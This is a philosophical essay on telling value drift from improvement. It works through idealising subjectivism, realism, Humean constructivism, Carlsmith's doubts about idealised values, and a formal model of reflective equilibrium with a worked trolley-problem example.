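If Enoch is right, idealising subjectivists also have trouble distinguishing drift from improvement. Someone with no reason to idealise has to let *I*(*v*) equal *v*, so their current values become the standard for judging any change to them. Every change of values is then drift, and none is an improvement. The 2019 respondent took this position, saying that any change is bad by the old values and good by the new ones.

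Sobel replies that subjectivists have a reason to idealise that doesn't presuppose independent values. A careful test of which ice cream someone likes best would have them clean their palate between flavours and taste each when equally hungry. The test's designers don't need to know the answer in advance or think that the person ought to like a particular flavour. The precautions ensure that the person is responding to the ice cream and not to something they tasted earlier. Idealisation likewise aims at an accurate impression of what an option would be like, which is a non-evaluative fact. A desire based on a false impression isn't, in one sense, a desire for the thing as it really is, which is why people say they didn't really want something that disappoints them.

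Sobel also rejects Enoch's assumption that actual desires should be favoured over idealised ones by default. Enoch had argued that Railton's own motivation, that a person's good must not be alien to them, favours what the person wants now. Sobel answers that nobody is alienated from butter pecan ice cream merely because they haven't tried it, and that parents who say "try it, you might like it" are appealing to something the child already cares about.

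In his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch maintained that philosophers who give some responses a special status still owe an explanation. He had made much the same complaint against Donald Hubin, who appeals only to a person's actual intrinsic desires and uses information to find the means of satisfying them. Hubin doesn't need an idealised self, but Enoch asked why intrinsic desires should count when other desires don't. On Hubin's approach, people can be wrong about means, but information gives them no reason to revise an intrinsic desire.

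Sobel's reply gives someone who denies independent values a good reason to count Alfred's discovery about Doggo as an improvement, since Alfred's affection was for a conscious puppy and Doggo isn't one. The reply helps much less with other cases. Harriet may know exactly what her co-worker's suffering would be like and want it anyway, and Giovanni may understand suits and drowning perfectly well. Even if an accurate forecast made Harriet more clear-sighted about what she wants, it wouldn't settle whether she should side with her spite or with her wish to be rid of it. Smith's demand for coherence and Yudkowsky's appeal to the people we wish we were need a separate defence. In a related complaint, Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked the very different roles it can play in a subjectivist theory.

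### If there are independent truths about value

Realists who believe in independent evaluative truths can accept Enoch's comparison with the watch. They idealise to improve accuracy, just as people repair watches, because someone who is informed, calm and consistent is more likely to see what is valuable. But idealised values can still be wrong, as a well-kept watch can. On this view they are evidence about what matters, and the test for drift compares two sources of evidence without establishing which is more accurate.

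Suppose there is a true figure for Giovanni's duty to the distant child, and it is 0.8. His own reflection leads to 0.7, and the week among generous friends moves that end point to 0.75, so he has drifted toward the truth. If the true figure were 0.3, each round of his reflection would raise his verdict further above it. He would be improving by his own idealised standard while getting further from what he owes. A realist would prefer the drift in the first case to the improvement in the second.

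An intelligent, well-informed slave owner might reflect for years and only produce a more consistent defence of slavery, because he gives no weight to the slaves' suffering. If illness and dependence on other people then changed what he could feel for the slaves, he might reach different conclusions on reflection, and the realist would count the change as progress. Smith would probably reply that a fully rational slave owner would have reached those conclusions anyway, so the illness only made him reach them sooner. Because no one has observed a fully rational slave owner, it is hard to settle whether Smith's reply is true.

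A realist has no reason to regard drift as bad in itself. Drift changes people's powers of reflection, and its effect depends on how accurate those powers were before. A realist who thinks they are already reliable will expect most disturbances to make them worse, while one who thinks upbringing has badly distorted them will be more hopeful that drift will improve them.

Railton called his account a form of realism, which can be misleading here. He believed there are facts about a person's good, but took them to be natural facts about what A+ would want for A. On his account, A+'s answer settles what is good for A, so if that answer changed, A's good would change with it, and the change couldn't be progress toward some further truth about A's good.

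### If value comes from the agent's own standpoint

Sharon Street's Humean constructivism, developed in papers from 2008 and 2010, also rejects independent truths about value, but it relies less on imaginary selves. Mitchell (2023), in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, describes it as the view that agents construct truths about their moral reasons. They construct these truths from their own evaluations (whatever they take to be good or bad, required or optional) and any non-evaluative facts that bear on them. A person's reasons are whatever follows from these evaluations and facts, whether or not the person has noticed.

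People can therefore be wrong about their reasons, sometimes badly. Giovanni thinks he may buy the suit, but his other evaluations count against this if he holds them more firmly. On this view, people improve their values when they see more of what their own standpoint already implies. Their values drift when part of the standpoint changes in a way the rest didn't call for, which alters what the standpoint implies. No outside standard can rank the old standpoint against the new one, so the constructivist has no equivalent of the 0.8 figure that would let a realist welcome some of Giovanni's drift.

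Kantian constructivists, such as Christine Korsgaard, think that some moral reasons follow from the standpoint of any agent, whatever else that agent values. If so, those reasons can't drift, though people can stop recognising them. Humean constructivists deny that such reasons exist, so they face an objection about coherent villains. Mitchell imagines an informed and perfectly consistent man whose evaluations favour creeping up on people at night and slashing them to pieces. From his own standpoint, he seems to have reason to do it. If a stroke made him gentle, most of us would say he had improved, but a Humean constructivist would have to call the change drift unless something in his old standpoint supported it.

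Mitchell argues that constructivism can answer the objection about villains, but accepts that the theory will still conflict with some ordinary intuitions about how moral reasons depend on the agent. He also proposes a version that brings idealisation back by building a person's reasons only from the evaluations they hold during peak experiences, which are brief periods of intense joy and apparent insight. His example is someone who watches the sun rise from the top of Kilimanjaro and feels a love for all conscious creatures so strong that their self-concern disappears.

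This proposal would change which events count as drift. A climber might become mean and suspicious in daily life, but if he would still feel the same love on the mountain, his idealised values would be unchanged and he would have suffered only a setback. If he would now feel contempt on the mountain for everyone below, he would have drifted, even if he treated people no worse than before. Mitchell has to explain why evaluations made on a mountain top deserve more authority than those made at home. He can't simply answer that they are more accurate about what matters, because a constructivist doesn't believe in a separate truth for them to match.

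## Does each person have one set of idealised values?

Whether Mitchell's climber has drifted depends on whether we consult him on the mountain or at home. If one of those selves represents him better than the other, there is a fact about whether his idealised values have changed. If neither does, the test gives two answers, and "this changed his idealised values" has no definite truth value until somebody chooses between them. Someone who fears that a new job is corrupting their values would get little help from hearing that the answer depends on which idealisation they use.

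The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that people may well be in this position. Idealising subjectivism had been something like his best guess about metaethics. Giovanni, Harriet and the others come from his list of cases that make the view attractive. He then asks how we could tell a procedure that idealises someone from one that merely changes them.

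Clippy's programmers could make it cleverer and better informed, and easily check after each upgrade that its goal slot still reads "maximise paperclips". The check works because Clippy's goal exists apart from anything Clippy does or would do. Idealising subjectivists can't run this check on a human, because they hold that a person's values are whatever comes out of the idealisation procedure. They therefore can't reject a procedure for failing to preserve those values, or for missing an independent truth, since they don't believe in one. Yet they have to reject some procedures, because a skilled enough surgeon could rewire anyone to want only to eat bricks.

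Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such slot but grants that others may dispute this. Someone who thinks the brain contains a separate record of a person's ends could reject the argument at this step.

### Galaxy Joe

Most accounts of idealisation give the idealised person full information, or at least all the relevant information. Carlsmith takes this literally. No human brain could hold that much, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe describes his favourite world, in which light bounces between tiny mirror-like machines computing something humans have no concept for. He says that what they compute is a little like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and thinks it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns that this would be a terrible mistake.

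If Carlsmith went through the enlargement, he would agree with galaxy Joe. That doesn't show that galaxy Joe is right, even relative to Carlsmith, because thorough enough brainwashing would also make him agree with the result. Galaxy Joe may have noticed something precious that Carlsmith can't appreciate, or he may have become an alien who happens to have started out as Carlsmith.

Rosati had earlier doubted that one adviser could understand every life a person might lead, and that the person would have reason to defer to such an adviser. In the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, a review of her article gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. An adviser would need empathy to fully grasp how this hurts them, but if the woman has none, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. The galaxy Joe case goes further, because the woman could at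 least understand the advice, whereas Joe can't explain his to Carlsmith at all.

We could also try to idealise a dog's values. But when deciding whether to have a sick dog put down, few people would think they should ask what it would want if it were vastly more intelligent and knew everything. Carlsmith admits that this is more a hazy suspicion than a precise objection, but we still need to explain why idealisation has more authority for humans. A natural answer is that humans, unlike dogs, care about being better informed and try to correct themselves. That answer relies on the person's own attitudes, and some idealisers would prefer to choose a procedure without doing so.

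### Choosing a procedure without asking the person

Full information is the most promising candidate for a procedure that suits everyone. It prevents mistakes about means, but idealisation is supposed to do more than that. Sobel defends it on the grounds that it gives people an accurate impression of their options. Carlsmith also finds some appeal in the idea that, if there are no independent truths about value, someone who knows everything already has all the help they could get from outside themselves. Such a person has no reason to delay a decision in case they learn something new.

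Full information may not settle what a person's idealised values would be, because people have to acquire it in some order. Carlsmith imagines someone who meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. Had he met somebody else that year, he might have become a different sort of person and read Seneca too late for it to matter much. Idealised reflection could be path-dependent in the same way, even if everyone eventually learned the same facts.

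Sobel's ice cream testers can deal with this by cleansing their palates between flavours, and by changing the order to see whether their preference stays the same. Someone who has spent ten years with Suzy can't remove the effects of those years. If we instead ask what some fully informed version of the person would value, regardless of how they became informed, several versions might qualify equally well and value very different things.

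Information also can't resolve a conflict between ends, at least according to the followers of Hume who find idealising subjectivism most attractive. They think people can learn from facts how to get what they want, but not what to want for its own sake. If that's true of the few facts we know now, it should also be true of all the facts. A man torn between helping his family and helping needy strangers could know exactly what each would gain and still be torn.

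So the procedure also has to say how to settle such conflicts. Someone who uses reflective equilibrium must decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. Carlsmith discusses a suggestion, which he credits to Nick Beckstead, that we import the methods that succeed in subjects where we can check the answers. If simple theories tend to be true in physics, for example, we would favour simple principles in ethics. Carlsmith questions this. Physicists have a reason to favour simplicity if it helps them find the truth, but on the subjectivist's view there is no independent truth in ethics to find.

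Other common features of idealisation raise similar doubts. People usually want the idealised self to judge calmly, but it's unclear why calm judgement is better than passionate judgement, or what counts as a bias when there is no correct answer to deviate from. Some propose that many copies of the person should argue and vote, which requires voting rules. Whoever fills in these details has to make value judgements, and different judgements may lead to different idealised values.

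### Letting the person choose

We could instead use whichever procedure the person actually favours. Yudkowsky did this in part when he appealed to the people we wish we were. But a person may not favour any one procedure, or wish to be any one kind of person. Carlsmith compares such a person to a group that can't agree on a voting rule and is told to settle the matter by voting under the best rule.

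There may be more than one reasonable interpretation of which method a person is using to work out their values. This is a problem for a defender who replies that each of us is already carrying out such a method, so idealisation only has to run it to the end. Bob, for example, would do something definite in any fully described situation, but which procedure he set up might depend on the weather, his breakfast or the books he had read recently. If we asked him which situation best represents his real method, his answer might depend on the weather too. We would have to interpret him to call one of these answers his method and the others noise.

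Even if Bob had a settled preference about how to reflect, it would be only one of his attitudes, just as Harriet's wish to be rid of her spite is only one of her desires. We would need a reason to use it to judge the others. The same is true of consistency. If Bob cares about it, it could be one value to balance against the rest, so we need a reason to let it eliminate conflicting values. Carlsmith suspects there is more to say for giving consistency this special role, but he leaves that to others.

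A more serious problem is that Bob could never be wrong about how to reflect, because his own preference would determine the procedure and no other standard could overrule it. The man who trusts his teacher completely might choose "ask the teacher" as his procedure, and his idealised values would then be whatever the teacher told him. People ordinarily accept that their methods are open to criticism. A woman who learned that her favourite way of reflecting would end her love for her brother might well count that against the method.

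We can't rule out that procedure by saying that the teacher's pupil wouldn't choose it if he thought about it properly. That is a claim about his idealised attitudes, and to assess it we would already need to know which idealisation to use.

We might break the circle by requiring only that a procedure ratify itself, meaning that a person who had been through it would choose it. Such a procedure is a fixed point, because going through it leads to choosing it again. But as Carlsmith argues, this test is too easy to pass. People have some reason to be grateful for a procedure whatever values it gives them. The pupil would probably recommend his teacher's instruction after twenty years of it. Someone brainwashed into sharing Clippy's goal might be grateful for the brainwashing because it taught them to make paperclips, which they now think are what matters.

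He also considers mixing actual and idealised attitudes by adding layers of checking. Ten copies of a person might think for a thousand years, taking only steps that another ten copies would approve after a thousand years of their own. But why not a hundred copies, or a billion years? In practice we could stop when more checking wasn't worth the trouble. Idealising subjectivists can't give that reason for ending the ideal process, because its output is supposed to make things valuable for the person, and a longer process might have found a mistake in that output.

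One commenter on the essay suggested idealising a person's values in small steps, with each version of the person approving the next. Someone worn down by danger and conflict could first imagine a safer version of themselves, and let that version decide how to continue. Carlsmith thought it would be reasonable to defer to this process. The commenter didn't claim that it solves the problem. The hard questions about which idealisation is best return after the obvious improvements, and even the early steps could change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

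### Would the procedures agree?

None of this would matter much if every reasonable procedure led to the same values. Carlsmith allows that extra copies and extra years might stop making a difference beyond some point, and that the order in which people read books or met one another might not matter. But when a commenter pressed him, he guessed that individuals' deliberation would be fairly sensitive to where they started. Both this and Michael Smith's prediction that all fully rational people would agree are guesses.

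Lukas Gloor argues that people can lose something by deferring to reflection when different procedures for reflection don't converge. He is disputing the reasoning that someone can hope for convergence, without expecting it, because they have nothing to lose. On that reasoning, they will find their idealised values if the procedures agree, and no outcome is better than any other if they don't. Gloor (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, had proposed dividing moral uncertainty into more exact notions, one of which is having under-defined values. A person's values are under-defined if even a complete description of their beliefs and psychology doesn't pick out a unique set of values as theirs. Such a person loses little by deferring to reflection if they have no firm convictions. But if they are already devoted to preventing suffering, they might give that up for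 the output of a fairly arbitrary procedure, which would be a real loss by their present values.

Gloor compares such people with someone who wants to be as fit as possible and learns that marathon runners and sprinters are both fit, but that no one can have both kinds of fitness at once. That person can commit to the marathon without thinking that sprinters have made a mistake. So if reflection doesn't converge on one set of values, that needn't weaken anyone's convictions, though it would mean that reflection alone didn't determine them.

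Another response is to tolerate vagueness. "Idealised values" could be a useful term even if it has borderline cases, as "bald" is useful even though no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. A theory that did give an exact number would be suspicious. But "bald" is useful because most heads are clear cases. If most of the changes that worry people, such as losing a religion or giving up medicine for music, turned out to be borderline, "idealised values" would lose most of its usefulness.

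How much we lose therefore depends on which conclusions the procedures have in common. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. If none of the plausible ones do, then devoting his life to eating bricks would be a mistake for him, however much those selves disagree about other things. They might also agree that any world they would create is better than the one he would create without further reflection.

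### A graded test

We can build this kind of agreement into the test for drift. The version below is our own, not Carlsmith's. It adapts a standard treatment of vague words, under which a man is clearly bald if he counts as bald wherever we might reasonably draw the line.

Let *P* be the set of acceptable idealisation procedures, and let *I*<sub>*p*</sub>(*v*) be the values that a procedure *p* in *P* yields when it starts from *v*. A change from *v* to *w* is *clear drift* if *I*<sub>*p*</sub>(*w*) differs from *I*<sub>*p*</sub>(*v*) for every *p* in *P*. It is a *clear improvement* if, for every *p* in *P*, *I*<sub>*p*</sub>(*w*) equals *I*<sub>*p*</sub>(*v*) and *w* is closer to it than *v* was. A *clear setback* has the same definition, except that *w* is further away. Any other change is *indeterminate*.

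Alfred's discovery about Doggo clearly improved his values if, under every acceptable procedure, he would have learned the truth and responded in the same way. If the accounts of Brandt, Railton and Yudkowsky are all acceptable, it is indeterminate whether the Harvard professor's attachment was an improvement, because it counts as a setback on one account, drift on another and an improvement on the third.

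Giovanni's numbers show that the test needs an adjustment. Suppose two procedures are acceptable for him. In the first, he only reflects, as before, and ends at 0.70. In the second, he gets to know the distant child before reflecting, which would set his verdict at 0.6 whatever it had been. Reflection then takes him to a quarter of 0.6 plus three quarters of 0.8, or 0.75. Swapping *a* and *b* keeps his two opinions the same but reverses their weights, so the second procedure would end at three quarters of 0.6 plus a quarter of 0.8, or 0.65.

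| Change | End point, reflection only | End point, meeting the child first | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | |
| One round of reflection | 0.70 | 0.72 | Clear improvement, if we ignore small shifts |
| A week among generous friends | 0.75 | 0.75 | Indeterminate |
| *a* and *b* trade places | 0.50 | 0.65 | Clear drift |

Taken literally, the definition doesn't count even a round of reflection as a clear improvement, because it lowers the second end point from 0.75 to 0.72. During that round, Giovanni lowered his standard to fit a verdict that meeting the child would have corrected. No change to his two opinions could be a clear improvement, because any change moves at least one end point. If he changes his standard, the second end point moves, since meeting the child replaces his verdict whatever it was. If he changes only his verdict, the first end point moves.

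The obvious remedy is to ignore small shifts, as with the original test. The table ignores shifts of 0.04 or less, but that limit is arbitrary. With a limit of 0.02, the round of reflection would be indeterminate.

The week among friends moves the first end point from 0.70 to 0.75. It leaves the second at 0.75 and brings Giovanni's verdict closer to it. His friends therefore corrupted him according to the first procedure and improved him according to the second. Treating his idealised values as a range would be more lenient, because both new end points fall within the original range of 0.70 to 0.75. The graded test is stricter because it compares each procedure's new result with that procedure's old one.

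Somebody still has to decide which procedures are acceptable, and Carlsmith's objections apply to choosing a set as much as to choosing a single procedure. Disagreement matters less with a set, though, because adding a procedure can make a clear case indeterminate but can't turn clear drift into clear improvement. Two people who accept at least one procedure in common, and use the same threshold for ignoring small shifts, will never reach opposite clear verdicts about the same change.

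The larger danger is making the set too broad. If it included Firth's ideal observer, by whose standard nothing is ever drift, no change could count as clear drift. Including brainwashing that always produced a lover of paperclips would have the same effect. The graded test is therefore useful only to someone who has already ruled out procedures that ignore the person's starting point.

### Choosing which selves to heed

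Carlsmith once thought idealising was a safe policy whichever theory of value was true. If there are independent truths that idealised people always recognise, idealising will find them. If idealised people sometimes miss those truths, idealising is still the best anyone can do. If idealising subjectivism is true, idealised attitudes determine what is valuable. He came to doubt this policy partly because it treats "idealise yourself" as a well-defined instruction. A realist may find this problem easier to accept, since several good ways of idealising can give different answers without casting doubt on there being a correct one.

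Carlsmith applies to subjectivism a contrast between passive and active ethics, terms he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Subjectivists are passive when they treat their idealised values the way realists treat the true values, as an existing standard they only have to match. Suppose a woman holds that whatever she would believe good with full information is good. She then gains full information and asks whether pleasure is good. Under her theory, it is good if she believes it is, so she has to find out whether she believes it. The theory can't settle that for her, so at some point she has to make up her mind. Carlsmith acknowledges that versions of the view based on desire may escape this problem, because people can find themselves wanting something without deciding to.

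Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing, and that they must make some of these choices before they have all the information. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thought the friend could refuse to follow such a self, even if every procedure led to it: "Your counterfactual self does not bind you." So even if the procedures converged, people would still have to decide whether to accept the result.

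This makes it unclear how anyone could choose badly. If the friend rejects Voldemort because he hates cruelty, he is relying on a current value, which idealisation was meant to let him question. Carlsmith says that a choice which creates a standard is in a sense infallible. One reader found this as odd as calling a taste in food infallible. Carlsmith agreed that the word might mislead, since deciding between the puppies and galaxy Joe's world would feel like something he could get badly wrong. He says he hasn't worked out his position.

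In practice, Carlsmith treats idealised selves as advisers. He sometimes imagines himself as a ghost with endless patience who can travel anywhere in space and time, but who isn't much cleverer than he is. He would listen if this ghost said "don't", and he trusts it more because he can understand it. If the ghost made copies of itself, founded a civilisation and built minds like galaxy Joe's, he would wish them well but feel less and less inclined to defer to them. A commenter objected that nobody chooses their ghosts from a neutral position, because whatever shaped the person also shaped which ghosts they imagine and trust. Carlsmith replied that he hadn't meant the ghosts to make the disagreements go away, only that the disagreements look different to people who accept that the decision is theirs.

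If he is right, the distinction between improvement and drift still applies once a person has settled which procedures to follow. Before that, a change is clearly improvement if it counts as improvement under every procedure the person might reasonably choose, and clearly drift if it counts as drift under every one. Other changes are indeterminate. Settling on one of those procedures for the first time wouldn't be drift, because the person had no definite idealised values on the disputed questions for the choice to change.

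The order of events then matters. If Giovanni had decided in January that his duty to the child should depend on how he would feel after meeting the child, his week among generous friends in June would be an improvement. Suppose instead he decides this in July, after his new friends have made the idea attractive. The week still counts as an improvement by the procedure he has chosen, but he may have chosen that procedure only because of the week.

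## How can reflective equilibrium correct mistaken values?

If Giovanni asked moral philosophers which procedure to choose, most would probably recommend reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and says that philosophers use it even more often than they endorse it. People use it when they drop a principle because of a counterexample, or accept an unwelcome verdict because the principle behind it seems too good to give up.

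The idea began in logic, when Nelson Goodman asked in the 1950s what justifies the rules of deductive inference. He answered that rules and particular inferences justify each other, and described justification as "making mutual adjustments between rules and accepted inferences" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)*). We change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we won't give up. Rawls applied the same process to justice.

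Rawls begins by excluding judgements made in ignorance, in a panic or with something to gain, and keeps only considered ones. This step alone might correct Giovanni. He wants the suit, so his judgement that buying it is permissible is suspect. He could ask instead whether it would be permissible for a stranger to buy such a suit, and see whether his answer changes.

He then looks for principles that account for his remaining judgements. "Distance makes no difference to what we owe a child in danger" fits his verdict about the pond but not his verdict about the suit, so he has to qualify the principle or change the verdict. Either change may conflict with other judgements, so he has to check those too.

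Rawls also proposed discarding judgements that the person holds with little confidence. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues against this with an example in which two principles, P and Q, give opposite verdicts on ten cases. Someone weakly accepts P's verdict on all ten. They are completely confident of Q's verdict on one case and have no confidence in its other nine. If they discard the weak judgements, they will choose Q because it matches the only judgement left, although P does better in nine of the ten cases. The strong judgement might still outweigh the others, but Knight thinks the person should decide that during reflection. The encyclopedia adds the case of a man with far-right commitments who feels a faint pull towards equality but has little confidence in it. Under Rawls's proposal, he would discard the judgements that might have led him to better values.

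### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In a *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit their initial judgements and makes only minor changes to the judgements themselves. Knight compares the result to a grammar, which describes what a speaker already knows how to do. A narrow equilibrium can correct an isolated judgement that conflicts with most of the person's others, but it can do little about a mistake that nearly all of them share. For example, a slave owner who gives no weight to the slaves' suffering would end up with more systematic principles that still ignore it.

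Rawls preferred a *wide* equilibrium, in which a person considers many rival principles, ideally every one that their judgements could plausibly fit, along with the arguments for and against each. They may revise any of their judgements. Norman Daniels (1979, reprinted in *Justice and Justification*, 1996) described the aim as coherence among a person's considered moral judgements, their moral principles and their background theories. Background theories include views about what a person is, what morality is for and how societies work. They give the slave owner something besides his own moral judgements to reason from. If he accepts a theory of what makes someone a person, and the theory plainly applies to the people he owns, he has to revise either the theory or his view of slavery.

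New factual beliefs can also lead people to revise a moral principle, because a principle yields a verdict about a case only when combined with beliefs about that case. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), introducing a collection of papers on the method, report an example by Manuel Cordes. British law had a principle of double jeopardy, which barred courts from re-examining decided cases. In his account, the principle began to clash with people's convictions about particular cases after DNA testing arrived, so it was abandoned.

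Background theories can add support for a principle only if the reasons for believing them don't depend on the judgements they are meant to check. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and she adopts the principle that everyone should have enough. She defends it with two theories: that people should be badly off only through their own genuine choices, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together these support the principle, but if she believes the second theory only because of her original conviction, she has counted that conviction twice.

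Daniels's *independence constraint* rules this out by requiring that the judgements behind a background theory differ from those that support the principle directly. D. W. Haslett objected that people could satisfy it artificially, by keeping some moral judgements in reserve and using them later to support a background theory. Knight replies that a judgement which supports the principle always counts as direct support, so nobody can hold it back for a second use. Michael DePaul considers the constraint superfluous, because anyone who concocted background theories to match their moral judgements wouldn't be following the method. That seems right about deliberate cheating, but people can also rely on the same conviction twice without noticing.

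### Do first judgements deserve priority?

DePaul also distinguished two ways of revising judgements. On the conservative version, a person changes a judgement only to remove a conflict, and which judgement they change depends on how strongly they held each one at the start. DePaul remarked that, given those starting points, perhaps a machine could do the rest. On the radical version, which he preferred, initial judgements have no priority. A person may read Marx or Nietzsche, be persuaded, and come to hold values that have little in common with their old ones. Catherine Elgin takes a position in between. She presumes in favour of initially credible judgements but allows good reasons to overturn them.

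Knight sides with DePaul, arguing that the conservative version assumes we start out knowing as much about morality as we ever will. He also gives a role to experiences other than arguments. For example, a white middle-class man might watch a film about the daily lives of black working-class women, which contains no philosophy but shows him something his own life has not. Knight asks people to seek out any available activities that might offset the biases of their upbringing, and to find out why others disagree with them, although the final decision remains their own.

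The version Giovanni adopts affects what counts as drift for him. On the conservative version, his starting judgements and the strength with which he holds them largely fix his idealised values, so a film that changed what he would conclude would be an outside influence. On the radical version, watching the film may be part of idealisation, but someone then has to decide which experiences correct a bias and which create one. The slave owner could spend a month with other slave owners and claim that this corrected a bias he got from his abolitionist schoolteacher.

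### A formal model

These descriptions leave unclear how a person should weigh a neat principle against a firm verdict. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a model of narrow reflective equilibrium that a computer can run. In the model, a topic is a finite list of sentences and their negations, with a fixed record of which sentences imply which.

A person's *commitments*, *C*, are the sentences they accept. They may not accept a sentence together with its own negation, but they may hold less obvious contradictions like Giovanni's, and they needn't have a view on everything. Their *theory*, *T*, is a set of sentences serving as principles. It must be fully consistent, and its content is everything that follows from it. *C*<sub>0</sub> stands for the commitments the person started with. The model rates each combination of commitments and theory with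 an achievement function:

*Z* = α<sub>A</sub>*A* + α<sub>S</sub>*S* + α<sub>F</sub>*F*.

The three weights are zero or more and add up to one. *A*, for account, measures how well the theory's content matches the current commitments. *S*, for systematicity, is higher when a few principles imply a lot. *F*, for faithfulness, measures how much of *C*<sub>0</sub> the person has kept. Each has a maximum of 1:

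*A* = 1 − (*d*<sub>A</sub>/*N*)²  
*S* = 1 − ((*k* − 1)/*m*)²  
*F* = 1 − (*d*<sub>F</sub>/*N*)²

Here *N* is the number of sentences in the topic, not counting negations. The penalty *d*<sub>A</sub> rises by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but on which the person has no view. The theory has *k* principles and *m* sentences in its content, so a theory with a single principle always gets the maximum score for systematicity, while an empty theory gets zero. The penalty *d*<sub>F</sub> rises by 1 for each initial commitment that the person has dropped or reversed. New commitments do not raise it.

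The process alternates between two rules. First the person keeps their commitments and adopts the theory that maximises *Z*. Then they keep that theory and adopt the commitments that maximise *Z*. If several options tie, they keep the current one if it is among them, and otherwise choose at random. They stop when they reach a fixed point, where neither rule changes anything.

*Z* never falls. At every step, the person's current theory or set of commitments is one of the options, so the best option scores at least as high. Under the tie rule, they change something only when *Z* strictly rises, so they can never return to a state they have left. A finite list of sentences allows only finitely many combinations of commitments and theory, so every run must end.

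The proof does not establish whether a run ends at the best state available, which Beisbart and colleagues call a global optimum. They call a global optimum a *full* reflective equilibrium if its theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. They ran the process from 500 random starting points on a small topic of seven sentences. It ended at a global optimum in 95 per cent of cases, and 75 per cent of those optima were full equilibria. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent.

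One of their examples resembles Giovanni's situation. A person begins with four commitments, one of which contradicts another. A single principle implies three of them, and the person ends up accepting that principle and dropping the fourth commitment. In the model, which commitment the person gives up depends on which ones a simple theory can explain.

The process removes contradictions less reliably than this example suggests. *Consistency*, a chapter of a later simulation study, tested the original model with many starting points and weights. About 46 per cent of the end points reached from inconsistent commitments were consistent. Reflection also introduced contradictions in some cases, as about 4 per cent of the end points reached from consistent commitments were inconsistent.

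### Giving up a verdict about the trolley

An example from later work on the model is small enough to calculate by hand. It uses four sentences from a reconstruction of a 2008 article by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Three are verdicts:

- A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
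- A bystander on a bridge must not push a heavy man in front of the trolley to save the five.

The fourth is the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. It implies the verdicts about the judge and the bridge, and also that the bystander at the switch may not divert the trolley. The person starts with the three verdicts and no view on the principle. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

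Under the first rule, the person chooses a theory. With the principle as the whole theory, the penalty for account is 1 for the contradicted verdict plus 0.3 for the principle itself, which the person doesn't yet accept. *A* is therefore 1 − (1.3/4)², or about 0.894. Systematicity and faithfulness are both 1, so *Z* is about 0.942. Adding a verdict as a second principle would lower systematicity without implying anything new. The best theory without the principle uses the three verdicts as separate principles. It matches the commitments almost perfectly, but systematicity falls to 0.75 and *Z* to about 0.909. The person therefore adopts the single principle as their theory.

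Now they revise their commitments. Two options are worth comparing with leaving everything as it was:

| Commitments after the theory is chosen | *A* | *S* | *F* | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three verdicts, unchanged | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Accept the principle, keep all three verdicts | 0.938 | 1 | 1 | 0.966 |
| Accept the principle, reverse the bystander verdict | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

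The person now judges that the bystander may not divert the trolley. Applying either rule again changes nothing, and no other state scores higher, so the person has reached a full reflective equilibrium.

The last two rows differ only in account and faithfulness. Reversing the verdict raises *A* by 0.0625 and lowers *F* by the same amount, so it is worth doing exactly when α<sub>A</sub> is greater than α<sub>F</sub>. If the weights are equal, the options tie and the person chooses at random. If we swap the weights, so that account has 0.10 and faithfulness has 0.55, the person still adopts the principle but keeps the bystander verdict. They end up accepting a general rule and a verdict that breaks it, a contradiction they didn't start with.

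*The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, an appendix to the same simulation study, proves a general result for versions of the model that don't square the penalties. If account has more weight than faithfulness, every global optimum is a full equilibrium. If faithfulness has more weight, every global optimum keeps all the initial commitments, including any contradictions among them. The proof doesn't apply to the original model, where squaring penalises the second deviation more than the first. If a fixed theory contradicted two verdicts instead of one, the person would reverse both only if account had more than three times the weight of faithfulness, and would keep both only if faithfulness had more than three times the weight of account. In between, they would reverse one verdict and keep the other, even though it contradicts their theory.

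Setting the weight on faithfulness to zero wouldn't give us DePaul's radical version. Any single principle would then score a perfect 1, provided the person accepted whatever followed from it and nothing else, and this includes the principle that the judge *may* frame the innocent person. A run that starts from the three verdicts would still end with the original principle, because the search begins near it, but the achievement function would no longer rank that result above the monstrous one. DePaul's convert is more constrained, because they are persuaded by a new conviction formed while reading or living through something. The model doesn't allow new convictions to form during a run.

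### Is the change a correction?

The three verdicts were consistent with one another, so the person in the trolley example didn't have Giovanni's problem. They reversed the bystander verdict so that a single principle could cover everything they believed about the topic. Whether that was a correction depends on the standard we use.

By the standard of *Z*, the change was an improvement, since the score rose from 0.942 to 0.994. The earlier test for improvement gives the same result if we treat this process as the idealisation procedure and include the weights in the person's values. The person has moved to where their own reflection was leading, and they would stay there if they started again from their new commitments. That new run would score a perfect 1, because faithfulness would now be measured against commitments that no longer include the old verdict, so the score would not show that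 the person had given anything up.

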